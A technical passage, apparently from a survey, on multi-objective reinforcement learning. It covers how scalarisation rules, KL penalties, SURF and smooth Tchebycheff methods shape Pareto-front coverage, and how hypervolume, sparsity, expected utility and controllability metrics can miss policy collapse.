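$$\frac{\pi_w(A)}{\pi_w(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(w_1 - 0.8)/b}.$$

At the former tie, $w_1 = 0.8$, the exponential equals 1, so the model produces A and B in the same ratio as the reference policy. As $w_1$ increases, the odds shift smoothly towards A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, A's share of their combined probability rises from 10% to 90% as $w_1$ increases by about $4.4b$.

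Differentiating $\pi_w$ shows how fast the expected returns respond to the weights:

$$\frac{\partial J_m}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{b}\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}(r_m, r_k).$$

With two rewards, raising $w_1$ lowers $w_2$ by the same amount, so return $m$ changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,\, r_1 - r_2)/b$. The returns therefore change quickly where the policy spreads its probability over responses with different trade-offs, and slowly where it nearly always gives the same response. The table shows the returns for a uniform reference policy and three penalty strengths.

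| Penalty $b$ | $w_1 = 0.5$ | $w_1 = 0.7$ | $w_1 = 0.9$ | Second step relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.62, 0.62) | (0.68, 0.56) | (0.73, 0.50) | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | (0.77, 0.77) | (0.85, 0.59) | (0.95, 0.22) | 1.9 |
| 0.02 | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.79) | (1.00, 0.01) | 147 |

With $b = 0.1$, moving the first weight from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the returns almost twice as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.7. At a weight of 0.5, the policy already gives response B 91% of the time, so there is little variance and changing the weight has less effect. At $b = 0.02$, the policy is so close to deterministic that the first step has almost no effect and the second moves the returns along nearly the whole edge.

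This calculation is for one prompt. If ties occur at different weights for different prompts, the average returns over all prompts change more evenly, because each small change in the weights affects only some prompts. The user still sees abrupt changes on individual prompts.

### The front of the penalised problem

As with CAPQL's entropy bonus, the sweep now traces the front of a modified problem. The returns at equal weights, (0.77, 0.77), are not on the original front, because always giving response B earns (0.8, 0.8). The sweep also doesn't reach the ends of the original front. With all the weight on the first reward and $b = 0.1$, the returns are (0.98, 0.10) instead of (1, 0).

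If closeness to the reference policy counts as a third objective, each penalised solution with positive weights on both rewards is Pareto-optimal for the three objectives, because it maximises a weighted sum in which all three weights are positive. A developer who wants the model to stay near its starting point may prefer this front. But claims about covering "the" Pareto front need to specify the penalty, because the front changes with $b$.

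The table also shows a trade-off in choosing $b$. A strong penalty spaces the solutions evenly but keeps them well inside the original front, while a weak one brings them close to the front but makes most weights lead to a corner.

### Uneven spacing on smooth fronts

Spacing can be uneven without flat edges or a penalty. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) explain why evenly spread weights give unevenly spread points even on convex curves. Each weight corresponds to a slope of the front, so an even spread of points often needs a very uneven set of weights.

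On a smooth front with two rewards, the weighted sum is highest where the front is perpendicular to the preference vector. As $w_1$ changes, this vector turns at the rate $1/(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The curvature $\kappa$ measures how much the front's direction turns per unit of length, so the solution moves along the front at the speed

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)}.$$

On a quarter circle of radius 1, where the curvature is 1 everywhere, the speed is 2 at equal weights and 1 at the ends. Points are closer together where the front bends more sharply. The extreme cases are flat edges, where ties occur because the curvature is zero and the speed infinite, and corners, where the solution does not move.

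### SURF: choosing the weights to even out the spacing

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, keep linear scalarization and change only which weights the developer tries. For two objectives, let $v(w_1)$ be the speed at which the solution moves along the front. Adding up the speed from 0 to $w_1$ gives the distance travelled, and dividing by the total length gives the fraction of the front covered so far:

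$$\Phi(w_1) = \frac{\int_0^{w_1} v(p)\, dp}{\int_0^1 v(p)\, dp}.$$

To place $N+1$ points at equal distances, the method uses the weights at which $\Phi$ equals $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$.

For a single decision with a KL penalty, Jiang and colleagues derive the speed exactly. They subtract the full penalty from each return, and the resulting pair of objectives moves at

$$v(w_1) = \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}\;\, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r_1 - r_2).$$

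In the three-response example with $b = 0.02$, nine evenly spaced weights would put every point within 8% of an edge's length of a corner. The formula places the nine weights at 0, 0.5 and 1, and at about 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. These weights spread the points evenly, but the policy still changes as abruptly as before between 0.78 and 0.82. A slider for users would work better if it showed the position $\Phi$ along the front instead of the weight.

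In most problems the speed is unknown until the solutions are available, so SURF estimates the speed while it trains the solutions. It starts from evenly spaced weights and trains each solution for a limited number of steps. It then measures the straight-line distances between neighbouring solutions in objective space and fits a smooth increasing curve through their running totals. This gives a new estimate of $\Phi$, which SURF averages with the previous one, using a share $\alpha$ of the new estimate and $1-\alpha$ of the old. In the next round, it uses this average to choose new weights and continues training from the existing solutions.

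Jiang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges for two objectives. Each round multiplies the bound on the combined error in $\Phi$ and in the solutions by $1-\alpha/4$, down to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$. The floor exists because the procedure measures a curve at finitely many points. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the value used in their experiments, thirty rounds reduce the bound to about a tenth of its initial value, plus the floor.

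The proof assumes that a one-to-one change of variables makes the objectives strongly convex when they are written as costs to minimise. KL-penalised problems with finitely many states and actions satisfy this assumption if the policy visits every state often enough, because the state-action frequencies from the convexity proof provide the change of variables. The parameters of a neural network might not satisfy this assumption.

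The speed must also stay between two positive limits, and the number of weights that the theorem requires grows at least as fast as the ratio of these limits raised to the power 1.5. In the three-response example, the speed at 0.8 is about 3 times the speed at 0.5 if $b = 0.1$, but almost half a million times if $b = 0.02$. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the speed varies most, which is also when evenly spaced weights work worst.

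The experiments compared SURF with evenly spaced weights under equal training budgets on three simulated tasks and one language-model task. The gap ratio in the table is the longest distance between neighbouring solutions divided by the shortest, so a ratio of 1 means even spacing.

| Task | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Hypervolume of SURF relative to even weights |
|---|---|---|---|
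| DST: treasure value and travel time | 17.16 | 1.45 | 2.11 |
| Fishwood: fishing and wood collection | 1.75 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| MO-Mountaincar: speed and economy of action | 74.96 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts: quality and faithfulness | 5.89 | 2.93 | 1.07 |

On Fishwood, evenly spaced weights already covered the front fairly well, and SURF improved only the spacing of the solutions. On DST, SURF improved the spacing and more than doubled the hypervolume. Even spacing alone is weak evidence of a good solution set, because rewarded soups had a gap ratio of just 1.04 on DST although their solutions lay some distance from the front.

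The language-model result is less certain. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters, using PPO and a KL penalty of strength 0.05, and evaluated it on ten batches of 64 prompts. SURF's gap ratio had a standard deviation of 5.35 across these batches, larger than its mean. The gain in hypervolume, from 3.76 to 4.03, was smaller than one standard deviation. Spacing improved more clearly when measured as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, which fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Scoring the rewards without the KL term barely changed the spacing results.

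SURF also has the problem of units. Rescaling one reward changes distances in objective space, and therefore which points count as evenly spaced.

### Smooth Tchebycheff: one solution for each preference

A nonlinear rule can reach the inside of a flat edge without a permanent penalty. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, study smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which maximises

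$$u_w(J) = -\tau \log \sum_{m} \exp\left(\frac{w_m\,(z_m - J_m)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $z_m$ is an upper bound on return $m$ and $\tau$ controls the smoothing. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the largest weighted shortfall dominates the sum, and the rule becomes ordinary Tchebycheff scalarization.

Kubo and colleagues consider problems with finitely many states and actions, whose achievable return vectors form a convex polytope. Maximising $u_w$ is equivalent to minimising the sum of exponentials. With positive weights, this sum is strictly convex in the returns, so its value at the midpoint of two different return vectors is below the average of its values at the two. If two return vectors tied for best, their midpoint would also be achievable and would be better than both. Each preference vector therefore has exactly one best return vector, which is Pareto-optimal because raising any return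 raises $u_w$.

Conversely, every point on the front is best for some positive weights. The convexity argument gives a vector $\lambda$ with positive entries that is perpendicular to a face through the point. If we choose each weight so that $w_m \exp(w_m(z_m - J_m)/\tau) = c\lambda_m$ for a shared constant $c > 0$, the point is optimal, and we can adjust $c$ until the weights sum to one.

The third result is that if every weight is at least some $\delta > 0$, the distance between two best return vectors is at most a constant times the distance between their preference vectors. This property, Lipschitz continuity, rules out the jumps that occur with a plain weighted sum. But the constant in the proof can be very large. For the three-response example with $\tau = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and upper bounds of 1.01, it is about 2.7 million, while the whole front is 1.65 long.

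Continuity does not ensure even spacing either. The next table compares four rules on the same example, with ideal values of (1, 1) for the two Tchebycheff rules.

| First weight | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with KL penalty, $b = 0.1$ | Tchebycheff | Smooth Tchebycheff, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.77, 0.77) | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.80) |
| 0.7 | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.85, 0.59) | (0.84, 0.63) | (0.81, 0.75) |
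| 0.9 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.95, 0.22) | (0.92, 0.31) | (0.99, 0.06) |

Both Tchebycheff rules return points on the original front, but smoothing makes the spacing less even. With $\tau = 0.1$, the smoothed rule selects response B for every first weight from 0.33 to 0.67 and response A for every first weight above 0.91. For large $\tau$, it behaves like a weighted sum. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.01 moves the solutions for first weights of 0.7 and 0.9 back to (0.84, 0.64) and (0.93, 0.28), close to those of the unsmoothed rule.

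Kubo and colleagues derive an algorithm, CMDPI, to find these solutions. In each round, it gives reward $m$ a temporary weight proportional to $w_m \exp(w_m(z_m - J_m)/\tau)$, which rises as the reward falls further below its upper bound. It then solves a linear problem with these weights and a KL penalty towards the previous round's policy. Because the reference moves with the policy, the penalty fades as training converges and does not move the result off the Pareto front. They prove that after $k$ rounds the remaining gap in $u_w$ is at most a constant divided by $k$.

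When the first weight is 0.7 in the example, the temporary weights settle in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2. A and B tie at exactly these weights, and the algorithm holds the policy at one particular mixture of the two.

In a test with four states, two actions and 100 preference vectors, linear scalarization found only the corners of the front. CAPQL, the entropy-bonus method of Lu and colleagues, found points between the corners but was biased. CMDPI covered the front more evenly.

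For larger problems, Kubo and colleagues trained preference-conditioned networks, which their theorems do not cover. They ranked six methods (1 is best) on eight tasks with discrete actions. In hypervolume, CMDPI had the best average rank, 1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear scalarization. PCSAC, which uses the smooth Tchebycheff rule without the penalty towards the previous policy, averaged 3.00. All three methods shared a codebase, so the difference between CMDPI and linear scalarization probably comes partly from the rule and partly from the penalty. In expected utility, CMDPI had no clear lead, because its average rank was 3.12 and the next method's was 3.38, with uncertainties of more than 0.5.

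CMDPI's average sparsity rank was 3.25, behind C-MORL at 2.38 and PCSAC at 2.62, so the even coverage seen in the small test did not clearly carry over. Kubo and colleagues tested only PCSAC on continuous actions, because the full update is harder to run stably there. Without a learned model of the environment, PCSAC tied with COLA, a recent competitor, for the best hypervolume rank.

### When the network cannot represent every policy

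Both remedies and the convexity theorem rely on the problem being convex. A network with limited capacity may be unable to represent the mixtures that make the achievable set convex. Using a model simple enough to analyse exactly, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that weighted sums can then miss part of the front.

Their network predicts $k$ quantities from the same inputs. A shared linear layer compresses the inputs to $q$ numbers, and each task has a separate linear output that makes its prediction from them. The loss is squared error. If $q \geq k$, the network can fit every task as well as any linear model could, so the front is a single point. If $q < k$, the tasks compete for the shared layer.

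With $q = 1$, the shared layer can pass on only one direction, a unit vector $s$. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the vector of the best linear predictions for task $i$ on the training data. The network then captures $(\hat{y}_i \cdot s)^2$ of task $i$. Because this value is squared, $s$ serves the task equally well whether it points along $\hat{y}_i$ or against it. Hu and colleagues show that the achievable set therefore consists of $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, one for each pattern of signs across the $k$ tasks, counting a pattern and its reverse as the same. Where two surfaces meet, they can form a valley that no weighted sum selects.

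In a small example of this, three tasks have vectors of length 1 and pairwise inner products of −0.2. One choice of $s$ captures 0.36 of each task. This solution, (0.36, 0.36, 0.36), is Pareto-optimal because any other choice that captures more of one task captures less of another. Other choices give (0.6, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.6, 0.6). For any weights that sum to one, the best of these three drops the task with the smallest weight and scores at least 0.4. The balanced solution always scores 0.36, so weighted sums never select it.

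For $q = 1$, Hu and colleagues show that weighted sums reach the whole front if reversing the signs of some vectors $\hat{y}_i$ can make all pairwise inner products non-negative. Under mild assumptions about the shape of the front, the condition is also necessary. It always holds for two tasks, because reversing one vector is enough, but it fails in the example with three. If the vectors are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, the probability that it holds falls as $2^{-O(k^2)}$, where $k$ is the number of tasks. A similar condition covers $q = k-1$, and the cases in between remain open.

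Hu and colleagues also tested the prediction on SARCOS, a dataset of robot-arm movements, with three torques as tasks and $q = 1$. They trained networks with 100,000 random weightings. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, leaving a large central region empty. Two versions of MGDA, a method that combines the tasks' gradients at each step instead of using fixed weights, reached balanced solutions in that region, which shows that the missing points are achievable. Each version produced only one solution, so the experiment doesn't show that MGDA can trace the front.

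Randomising also fixes the problem here. Choosing among the three unbalanced solutions with equal probability captures 0.4 of each task on average, more than the balanced solution does. This requires several networks, or one large enough to reproduce their behaviour. With a preference-conditioned policy, the developer can instead mix behaviours the network has already learned by choosing the preference vector at random for each request, though only the averages improve.

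### What carries over to policies

The condition on signs is specific to linear networks with squared error, and Hu and colleagues say it is unclear whether their techniques extend to nonlinear networks. The single-point front of a large network also does not extend to tasks that conflict for reasons other than limited capacity, which is the only source of conflict in their model. An image editor, for example, can't both change a photograph and leave it untouched, however large its network is.

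What does carry over is that limited capacity can make the achievable set non-convex, and for policies two rewards are enough. Consider again the robot that starts in a hall and earns (1, 0) for going left twice or (0, 1) for going right twice. Suppose its network is so limited that it must go left with the same probability $p$ in every state. Its returns are $(p^2, (1-p)^2)$. Every value of $p$ gives a Pareto-optimal return vector among the policies that this network can represent, but the weighted return

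$$w_1\, p^2 + w_2\, (1-p)^2$$

is convex in $p$ and so always highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. Weighted sums find the two ends of the front and miss everything in between.

Giving the network the preference vector as an input does not remove this limit, because the robot still has only one $p$ to choose for each vector. Sharing one set of parameters across all preference vectors, as Panacea does, can add a second limit, because the parameters that give the best compromise across the vectors may not give the best representable policy for any one of them.

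Kubo and colleagues' uniqueness proof also fails without convexity, because the midpoint between two solutions may not be achievable. For the limited robot with equal weights and ideal values of (1, 1), smooth Tchebycheff scalarization with $\tau = 0.1$ selects the balanced policy, $p = 0.5$. With $\tau = 1$, $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ tie for best, and an arbitrarily small change in the weights switches the robot from always going left to always going right.

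## How coverage, spacing and collapse are measured

An experiment can test a preference-conditioned policy only at finitely many preference vectors. For each vector, researchers run the policy repeatedly and average the returns, which gives one point in objective space. The standard measures for the resulting set of points are hypervolume for coverage, sparsity for spacing and expected utility for value to users. A policy that ignores the preference vector can score well on all three, so several recent papers also measure how the returns change with the vector.

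### Definitions

Let $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(n)}$ be the non-dominated points, and let $v^{\text{ref}}$ be a reference point that is worse than all of them on every reward. Each point dominates the box between itself and the reference point. The hypervolume is the volume that these boxes cover together:

$$\mathrm{HV} = \mathrm{Vol}\left(\bigcup_{k=1}^{n} \left[v^{\text{ref}},\, v^{(k)}\right]\right).$$

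Papers use the name "sparsity" for different quantities. Ambadkar and colleagues define it as the mean distance between neighbouring points,

$$\frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \left\|v^{(k+1)} - v^{(k)}\right\|,$$

whereas de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, square the gaps and sort the returns separately for each reward:

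$$\frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \left(v_m^{[k+1]} - v_m^{[k]}\right)^2.$$

Here $v_m^{[k]}$ is the $k$-th value of reward $m$ in sorted order. Lower is better in both versions, but only the squared one reliably reflects how even the spacing is. For example, the points (0, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 0) are evenly spaced, while (0, 4), (0.1, 3.9) and (4, 0) are not. The mean distance is 2.83 for both sets, because on a straight front it equals the total length divided by the number of gaps. The mean squared distance is 8 for the even set and 15.2 for the uneven one.

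Expected utility also has two versions. Ambadkar and colleagues average the weighted return that the policy achieves under each preference vector. The version that de las Heras Molins and colleagues define pairs each preference vector with the best point in the whole set:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{\text{own}} = \mathbb{E}_w\left[w \cdot J(\pi_w)\right], \qquad \mathrm{EU}_{\text{best}} = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_k\, w \cdot v^{(k)}\right].$$

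### Three small fronts

The table compares three fronts, using (0, 0) as the reference point and uniformly distributed weights.

| Front | Points | Hypervolume | Mean gap | Mean squared gap | Expected utility (best point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1), (3, 3), (1, 4) | 11 | 2.24 | 5 | 3.33 |
| B | (4, 1), (1, 4) | 7 | 4.24 | 18 | 3.25 |
| C | (3, 3) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

Front C comes from a collapsed policy, which returns (3, 3) for every preference vector. The front still has a higher hypervolume than B and a sparsity of 0, the best possible value. Strictly, both sparsity formulas divide zero by zero for a single point, so *LEMUR* (2026) reports sparsity as undefined in such cases. Ambadkar and colleagues instead record 0 for several baselines on a simulated humanoid and interpret it as collapse.

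*LEMUR* also recommends reading sparsity together with hypervolume, because a collapsed front can look good on sparsity alone. That does not help in this example, because C scores better than B on both. Of the three measures, only expected utility ranks B above C.

C does well on hypervolume because a point in the middle dominates a large box. Removing (3, 3) from A lowers its hypervolume by 4, while removing either endpoint lowers it by only 1.

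### Reference points, units and larger fronts

The hypervolume ranking of B and C depends on the reference point. At (−2, −2), B scores 27 and C scores 25. At (1, 1), the ends of the front contribute nothing, so A and C tie at 4 and B scores 0.

Many papers derive the hypervolume reference point from the results. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses the worst value of each reward across all methods and preference vectors, minus a tenth of that reward's range. For the three fronts, this gives (0.7, 0.7) and puts C ahead of B. Adding a method that scores (−3, −3) moves the reference point to (−3.7, −3.7) and puts B ahead, although neither front has changed. Hypervolumes from papers with different baselines are therefore not comparable.

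Changing a reward's units does not affect hypervolume rankings if the reference point is converted too, because every volume is multiplied by the same factor. It can, however, change expected utility rankings. For example, a policy that always returns (4, 1) has an expected utility of 2.5, below C's 3. If the first reward's scores are multiplied by ten, the policy's expected utility rises to 20.5, above C's 16.5.

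Sparsity increases as a front grows. If every return in A doubles, every user is better off and the hypervolume rises from 11 to 44, but the mean gap doubles and the mean squared gap quadruples. Ambadkar and colleagues use this to explain why D3PO had higher sparsity than the baseline C-MORL on a two-reward ant robot, even though D3PO's hypervolume was more than twice the best baseline's. They therefore treat sparsity as secondary. Sparsity also depends on the number of preference vectors tested, since more points on the same front mean smaller gaps.

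### Good points for the wrong preferences

Suppose a policy produces all three points of front A but assigns them in reverse, giving (1, 4) to users who mainly want the first reward and (4, 1) to those who mainly want the second. Its hypervolume (11), sparsity and best-point expected utility (3.33) are unchanged, but its own-return expected utility is only 2.00, below the 3.00 of the collapsed policy. The difference between the two expected utilities measures how much users lose because the policy gives them the wrong one of its own solutions.

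A policy can have a high own-return expected utility without responding to preferences. One that always returns (3.5, 3.5) has an expected utility of 3.5 and a hypervolume of 12.25, both higher than those of a correctly ordered front A. *Which Preferences to Train On?* also reports a preference gap, the difference between the best-served and worst-served preferences, but cautions that a policy can make this gap small by ignoring the preference. C's weighted return is 3 for every user, so its gap is zero, whereas front A's best weighted returns range from 3 to 4.

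Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, tried to rule out collapse by comparing hypervolume with a baseline. They trained simulated humanoids to walk with five style rewards, each scaled from 0 to 1. A policy that ignored preferences and scored about 0.5 on every reward would have a hypervolume of $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$, and all their methods scored at least three times that. But a policy that ignored preferences and scored 0.8 on every reward would reach 0.33, more than the best method in that comparison. Their evidence of responsiveness comes instead from tests that vary the weights.

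### The controllability study

De las Heras Molins and colleagues call an agent controllable if changes in preference produce the desired changes in behaviour. Formally, they score the mapping from weights to returns separately for each reward and add up the scores. The score they recommend is Spearman's rank correlation. For reward $m$, it ranks the tested preference vectors by their weight $w_m$, ranks the resulting returns $J_m$, and correlates the two rankings:

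$$S_m = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(R(w_m),\, R(J_m)\right)}{\sigma_{R(w_m)}\; \sigma_{R(J_m)}},$$

where $R$ denotes ranks. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always gives a higher return, and −1 means the opposite. The correlation is undefined for a policy whose returns never change.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the measure on three games with three rewards each: Tetris, a multiplayer version of Snake, and MOBA, a simplified battle-arena game. They trained a preference-conditioned agent with MOPPO, a multi-objective variant of PPO, and compared it with two agents that received no preference vector, one trained with ordinary PPO and the other with MOPPO. For each method and game, they trained 30 agents with different random seeds and selected the best runs. They then ran the conditioned agent on 30 evenly spaced preference vectors.

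| Game | Hypervolume, PPO | Hypervolume, conditioned MOPPO | Rank correlations, conditioned MOPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.37 | avoiding death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, avoiding death 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | combos 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotation 0.70 |

In MOBA and Snake, ordinary PPO had the highest hypervolume and expected utility, although users could not steer it. The rank correlations show that the conditioned agent responded correctly to some weights in these games, but not all. In MOBA, the weight on destroying towers had almost no effect, and in Snake, raising the weight on eating the remains of other snakes reduced the return from doing so. The conditioned agent had the highest hypervolume and expected utility only in Tetris, where it also responded correctly to all three weights.

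The authors rightly conclude that the standard measures fail to capture controllability, but the hypervolume ranking in MOBA does reflect quality. They scaled returns to the range from 0 to 1 and placed the reference point 0.1 below the worst values, so the largest possible hypervolume is about $1.1^3 = 1.331$. PPO can reach 1.330 only if one of its points is close to the best result found on all three rewards at once. Almost any user would prefer that agent to one that can be steered among worse outcomes.

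Rank correlation ignores the size of the response, so an agent whose return rises by only a thousandth over the whole range of weights can still score 1. With three or more rewards, even a perfect agent may score below 1 on evenly spread preference vectors. Suppose the only options have returns of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.2). The first is better under weights of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the second is better under (0.4, 0, 0.6). A perfect agent therefore switches from the first option to the second, and its return on the first reward falls from 1 to 0 even though the weight on that reward has risen.

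### Sweeping one weight at a time

This problem disappears if the other weights keep their proportions while one weight rises. Dividing the objective by the total of the other weights turns it into $t J_m + u \cdot J$, where $u$ is fixed and $t$ rises with $w_m$. Let $J$ be the best return vector at $t$ and $J'$ the best at a larger value $t'$. Then

$$t J_m + u \cdot J \geq t J'_m + u \cdot J' \quad \text{and} \quad t' J'_m + u \cdot J' \geq t' J_m + u \cdot J.$$

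Adding the two inequalities gives $(t' - t)(J'_m - J_m) \geq 0$, so the return on reward $m$ cannot fall as $t$ increases. A clear drop in such a sweep therefore means that the policy is not optimal for the weighted sum, whatever the shape of the front.

Huang and colleagues run such sweeps with 15 values of one weight, from 0.05 to 0.95, and split the remaining weight equally among the other rewards. They measure the average slope of the swept reward's return, the average absolute slope of the other returns (leakage), and the ratio of the two (selectivity). Rank accuracy is the proportion of pairs of sweep points in which the higher weight gives the higher return.

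Because the weights are evenly spaced, the average slope simplifies to the total change divided by the range of weights:

$$\frac{J_m(0.95) - J_m(0.05)}{0.9}.$$

The 13 points in between cancel out, so a gradual response and a sudden jump between the same endpoints give the same number. Selectivity is also limited when rewards conflict, because some of the measured leakage is the trade-off that the user requested. For example, a policy that moves correctly along front A from (1, 4) to (4, 1) gains 3 on one reward and loses 3 on the other, so its selectivity is only 1.

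In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also swept the weights, using a set of resource-allocation problems modelled on city planning. Their ordering score rescales rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so a random order scores about 0.5. On one problem, Pareto Set Learning reached 92% of the ideal hypervolume with an ordering score of 0.65, while a PPO-based method reached 90% with an ordering score of 0.92. Only 27% of the Pareto Set Learning solutions were non-dominated, compared with 86% for the PPO-based method. Hypervolume does not reflect this difference because dominated points do not change it, however many there are.

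On a problem with 100 types of demand, a graph network had about four times the hypervolume of a plain network but a lower ordering score (0.67 against 0.86). The proportion of non-dominated solutions can also be misleading. A collapsed policy gets the maximum score of 1 because identical points do not dominate one another.

### Checks that separate the failures

The most direct way to check whether a policy responds to its weights is to plot the return of each reward against its weight while keeping the ratios between the other weights fixed. A flat line means the policy does not respond to that weight or one solution is best across the whole range. A falling line means the policy responds in the wrong direction. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add a band showing the returns of the agents without preference inputs, which helps distinguish a real response from random variation.

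Intermediate weights need a separate test because average slope and rank correlation can miss skipped solutions. For example, a policy that returns (1, 4) for every first weight below 0.5 and (4, 1) for every first weight above it has the same average slope as a policy that uses all of front A, and its rank correlation over a fine sweep is still about 0.87. A plain weighted sum often switches abruptly between corners of the front, so a jump can be correct. It is a failure if another known solution has a higher weighted return at that weight, as (3, 3) does here for first weights between 1/3 and 2/3.

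The number of distinct solutions exposes collapse that sparsity can hide. Random variation makes even an unresponsive policy produce slightly different averages, so two solutions should count as distinct only if they differ by more than repeated runs with the same preference vector. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, refine the count by using the share $q_k$ of preference vectors for which point $k$ is best:

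$$\text{effective coverage} = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\right).$$

Fronts A, B and C have effective coverages of 3, 2 and 1. A uniformly poor front can still have high effective coverage, so Bonin and colleagues also measure the abandoned preference mass. This is the share of preferences for which the best available weighted return is less than 90% of a baseline's. With A as the baseline, B abandons 13% of preferences and C abandons 44%. In their experiments on relabelling stored experience with the trade-off the agent had achieved, abandoned preference mass tracked the harm to performance more closely (correlation −0.73) than effective coverage did (0.40).

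Finally, the results need to hold across training seeds. Jiang and colleagues caution that their comparisons on GraphAllocBench show trends rather than statistically separated rankings, because results varied widely across the five seeds on the hardest problems. On one of these problems, the best method's share of the ideal hypervolume was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Selecting the best of many runs, as in the controllability study, shows what a method can achieve but not how often it does so.

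Combining seeds can also hide collapse. If one seed always returns (4, 1) and another always returns (1, 4), each has a hypervolume of 4, but their pooled points form front B, with a hypervolume of 7. If each seed's curve jumps at a different weight, the average curve rises smoothly even though no individual curve does. Researchers can avoid both errors by computing the measures and plotting the curves for each seed separately.

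## Controlled experiments in simulated robots and buildings

Ambadkar and colleagues tested applying the weights at all three points, using the same PPO-based agent on three simulated robots. The late version is their own method, D3PO, which also includes a penalty against collapse. Their ablations changed one component at a time, so they are better evidence about when to apply the weights than their comparison with other methods, which differ in many ways.

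### How D3PO trains one policy

D3PO uses two networks. The policy network takes the robot's state and the preference vector and outputs a probability distribution over actions. The critic takes the same inputs and predicts the future return of each reward separately. The training code compares these predictions with the rewards that followed to compute one unweighted advantage per reward for every action. The update then uses late scalarization, with one clipped loss per reward.

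The code then adds the diversity penalty. It perturbs the preference vector $w$ slightly to get a second vector $w'$ and measures how much the policy's behaviour differs between the two:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, w)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s, w')\big) - \alpha \sum_m |w_m - w'_m|\Big)^2\right].$$

The penalty is zero if the KL divergence between the policy's behaviour under two preference vectors equals $\alpha$ times the distance between the vectors. For $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $w' = (0.6, 0.4)$, the distance is 0.2, so with $\alpha = 1$ the target divergence is 0.2. The robots draw their actions from normal distributions. If only one joint's distribution changes with the preference and its standard deviation stays the same, its mean has to shift by 0.63 standard deviations to meet the target. A policy that ignores the preference vector has a divergence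 of 0 and a penalty of 0.04.

The penalty does not specify which way behaviour should change. A humanoid could satisfy it by swinging its arms differently for each preference vector, without improving either return, so the direction has to come from the clipped losses. It is also hard for a policy to meet the target at all distances between preference vectors. If the mean action shifts steadily with the preference, halving the distance between two vectors quarters the KL divergence but only halves the target. How strongly the policy must respond to preferences to meet the target therefore depends on the size of the perturbation.

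On the humanoid, the penalty's weight in the loss hardly mattered. Hypervolume stayed between 3.72 and 3.76 (in units of $10^5$) as Ambadkar and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 1, but it fell to 2.32 without the penalty. When they set $\alpha$ to 0, which makes identical behaviour the target, the policy collapsed and hypervolume was 2.50. At $\alpha = 10$, the target variation was too large and hypervolume was 3.20.

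### Comparison with other methods

The main experiments cover eight tasks. The hopper, a one-legged robot, trades forward speed against jumping height, and a second version adds energy use. The ant, a four-legged robot, has separate rewards for its speed along two perpendicular axes, and a second version adds a reward for energy. The humanoid has to move fast and use little energy. In the building task, the agent controls the heating in 23 zones and receives separate rewards on each of three floors for low energy cost, accurate temperature and few sudden changes in power. The other two tasks, a mining cart and a lunar lander, have discrete actions. Each method trained for five million steps on the continuous tasks and two million on the discrete ones, with five random seeds.

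D3PO had the highest average hypervolume in all eight environments. On the two-reward ant it reached 2.88, compared with 1.17 for the best baseline, PreCo, which adjusts conflicting gradients before each update. On the two-reward hopper the lead was much smaller, 1.35 against 1.20.

On the building task, D3PO's hypervolume was $7.77 \times 10^{31}$, compared with $6.38 \times 10^{31}$ for C-MORL, which trains many separate policies. This is a 22% difference, but because the volume has nine dimensions, a front 2.2% further from the reference point on every reward would produce the same gain. D3PO's expected utility was 1.7% higher, at 3,500 compared with 3,440.

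Ambadkar and colleagues gave each method the same amount of experience. They report that the original papers for two baselines, C-MORL and PG-MORL, counted the steps of only one of the six to eight processes these methods run in parallel, and they corrected for this in their comparison. All methods also used the same network size and PPO settings, which keeps the comparison simple but may suit some methods better than others.

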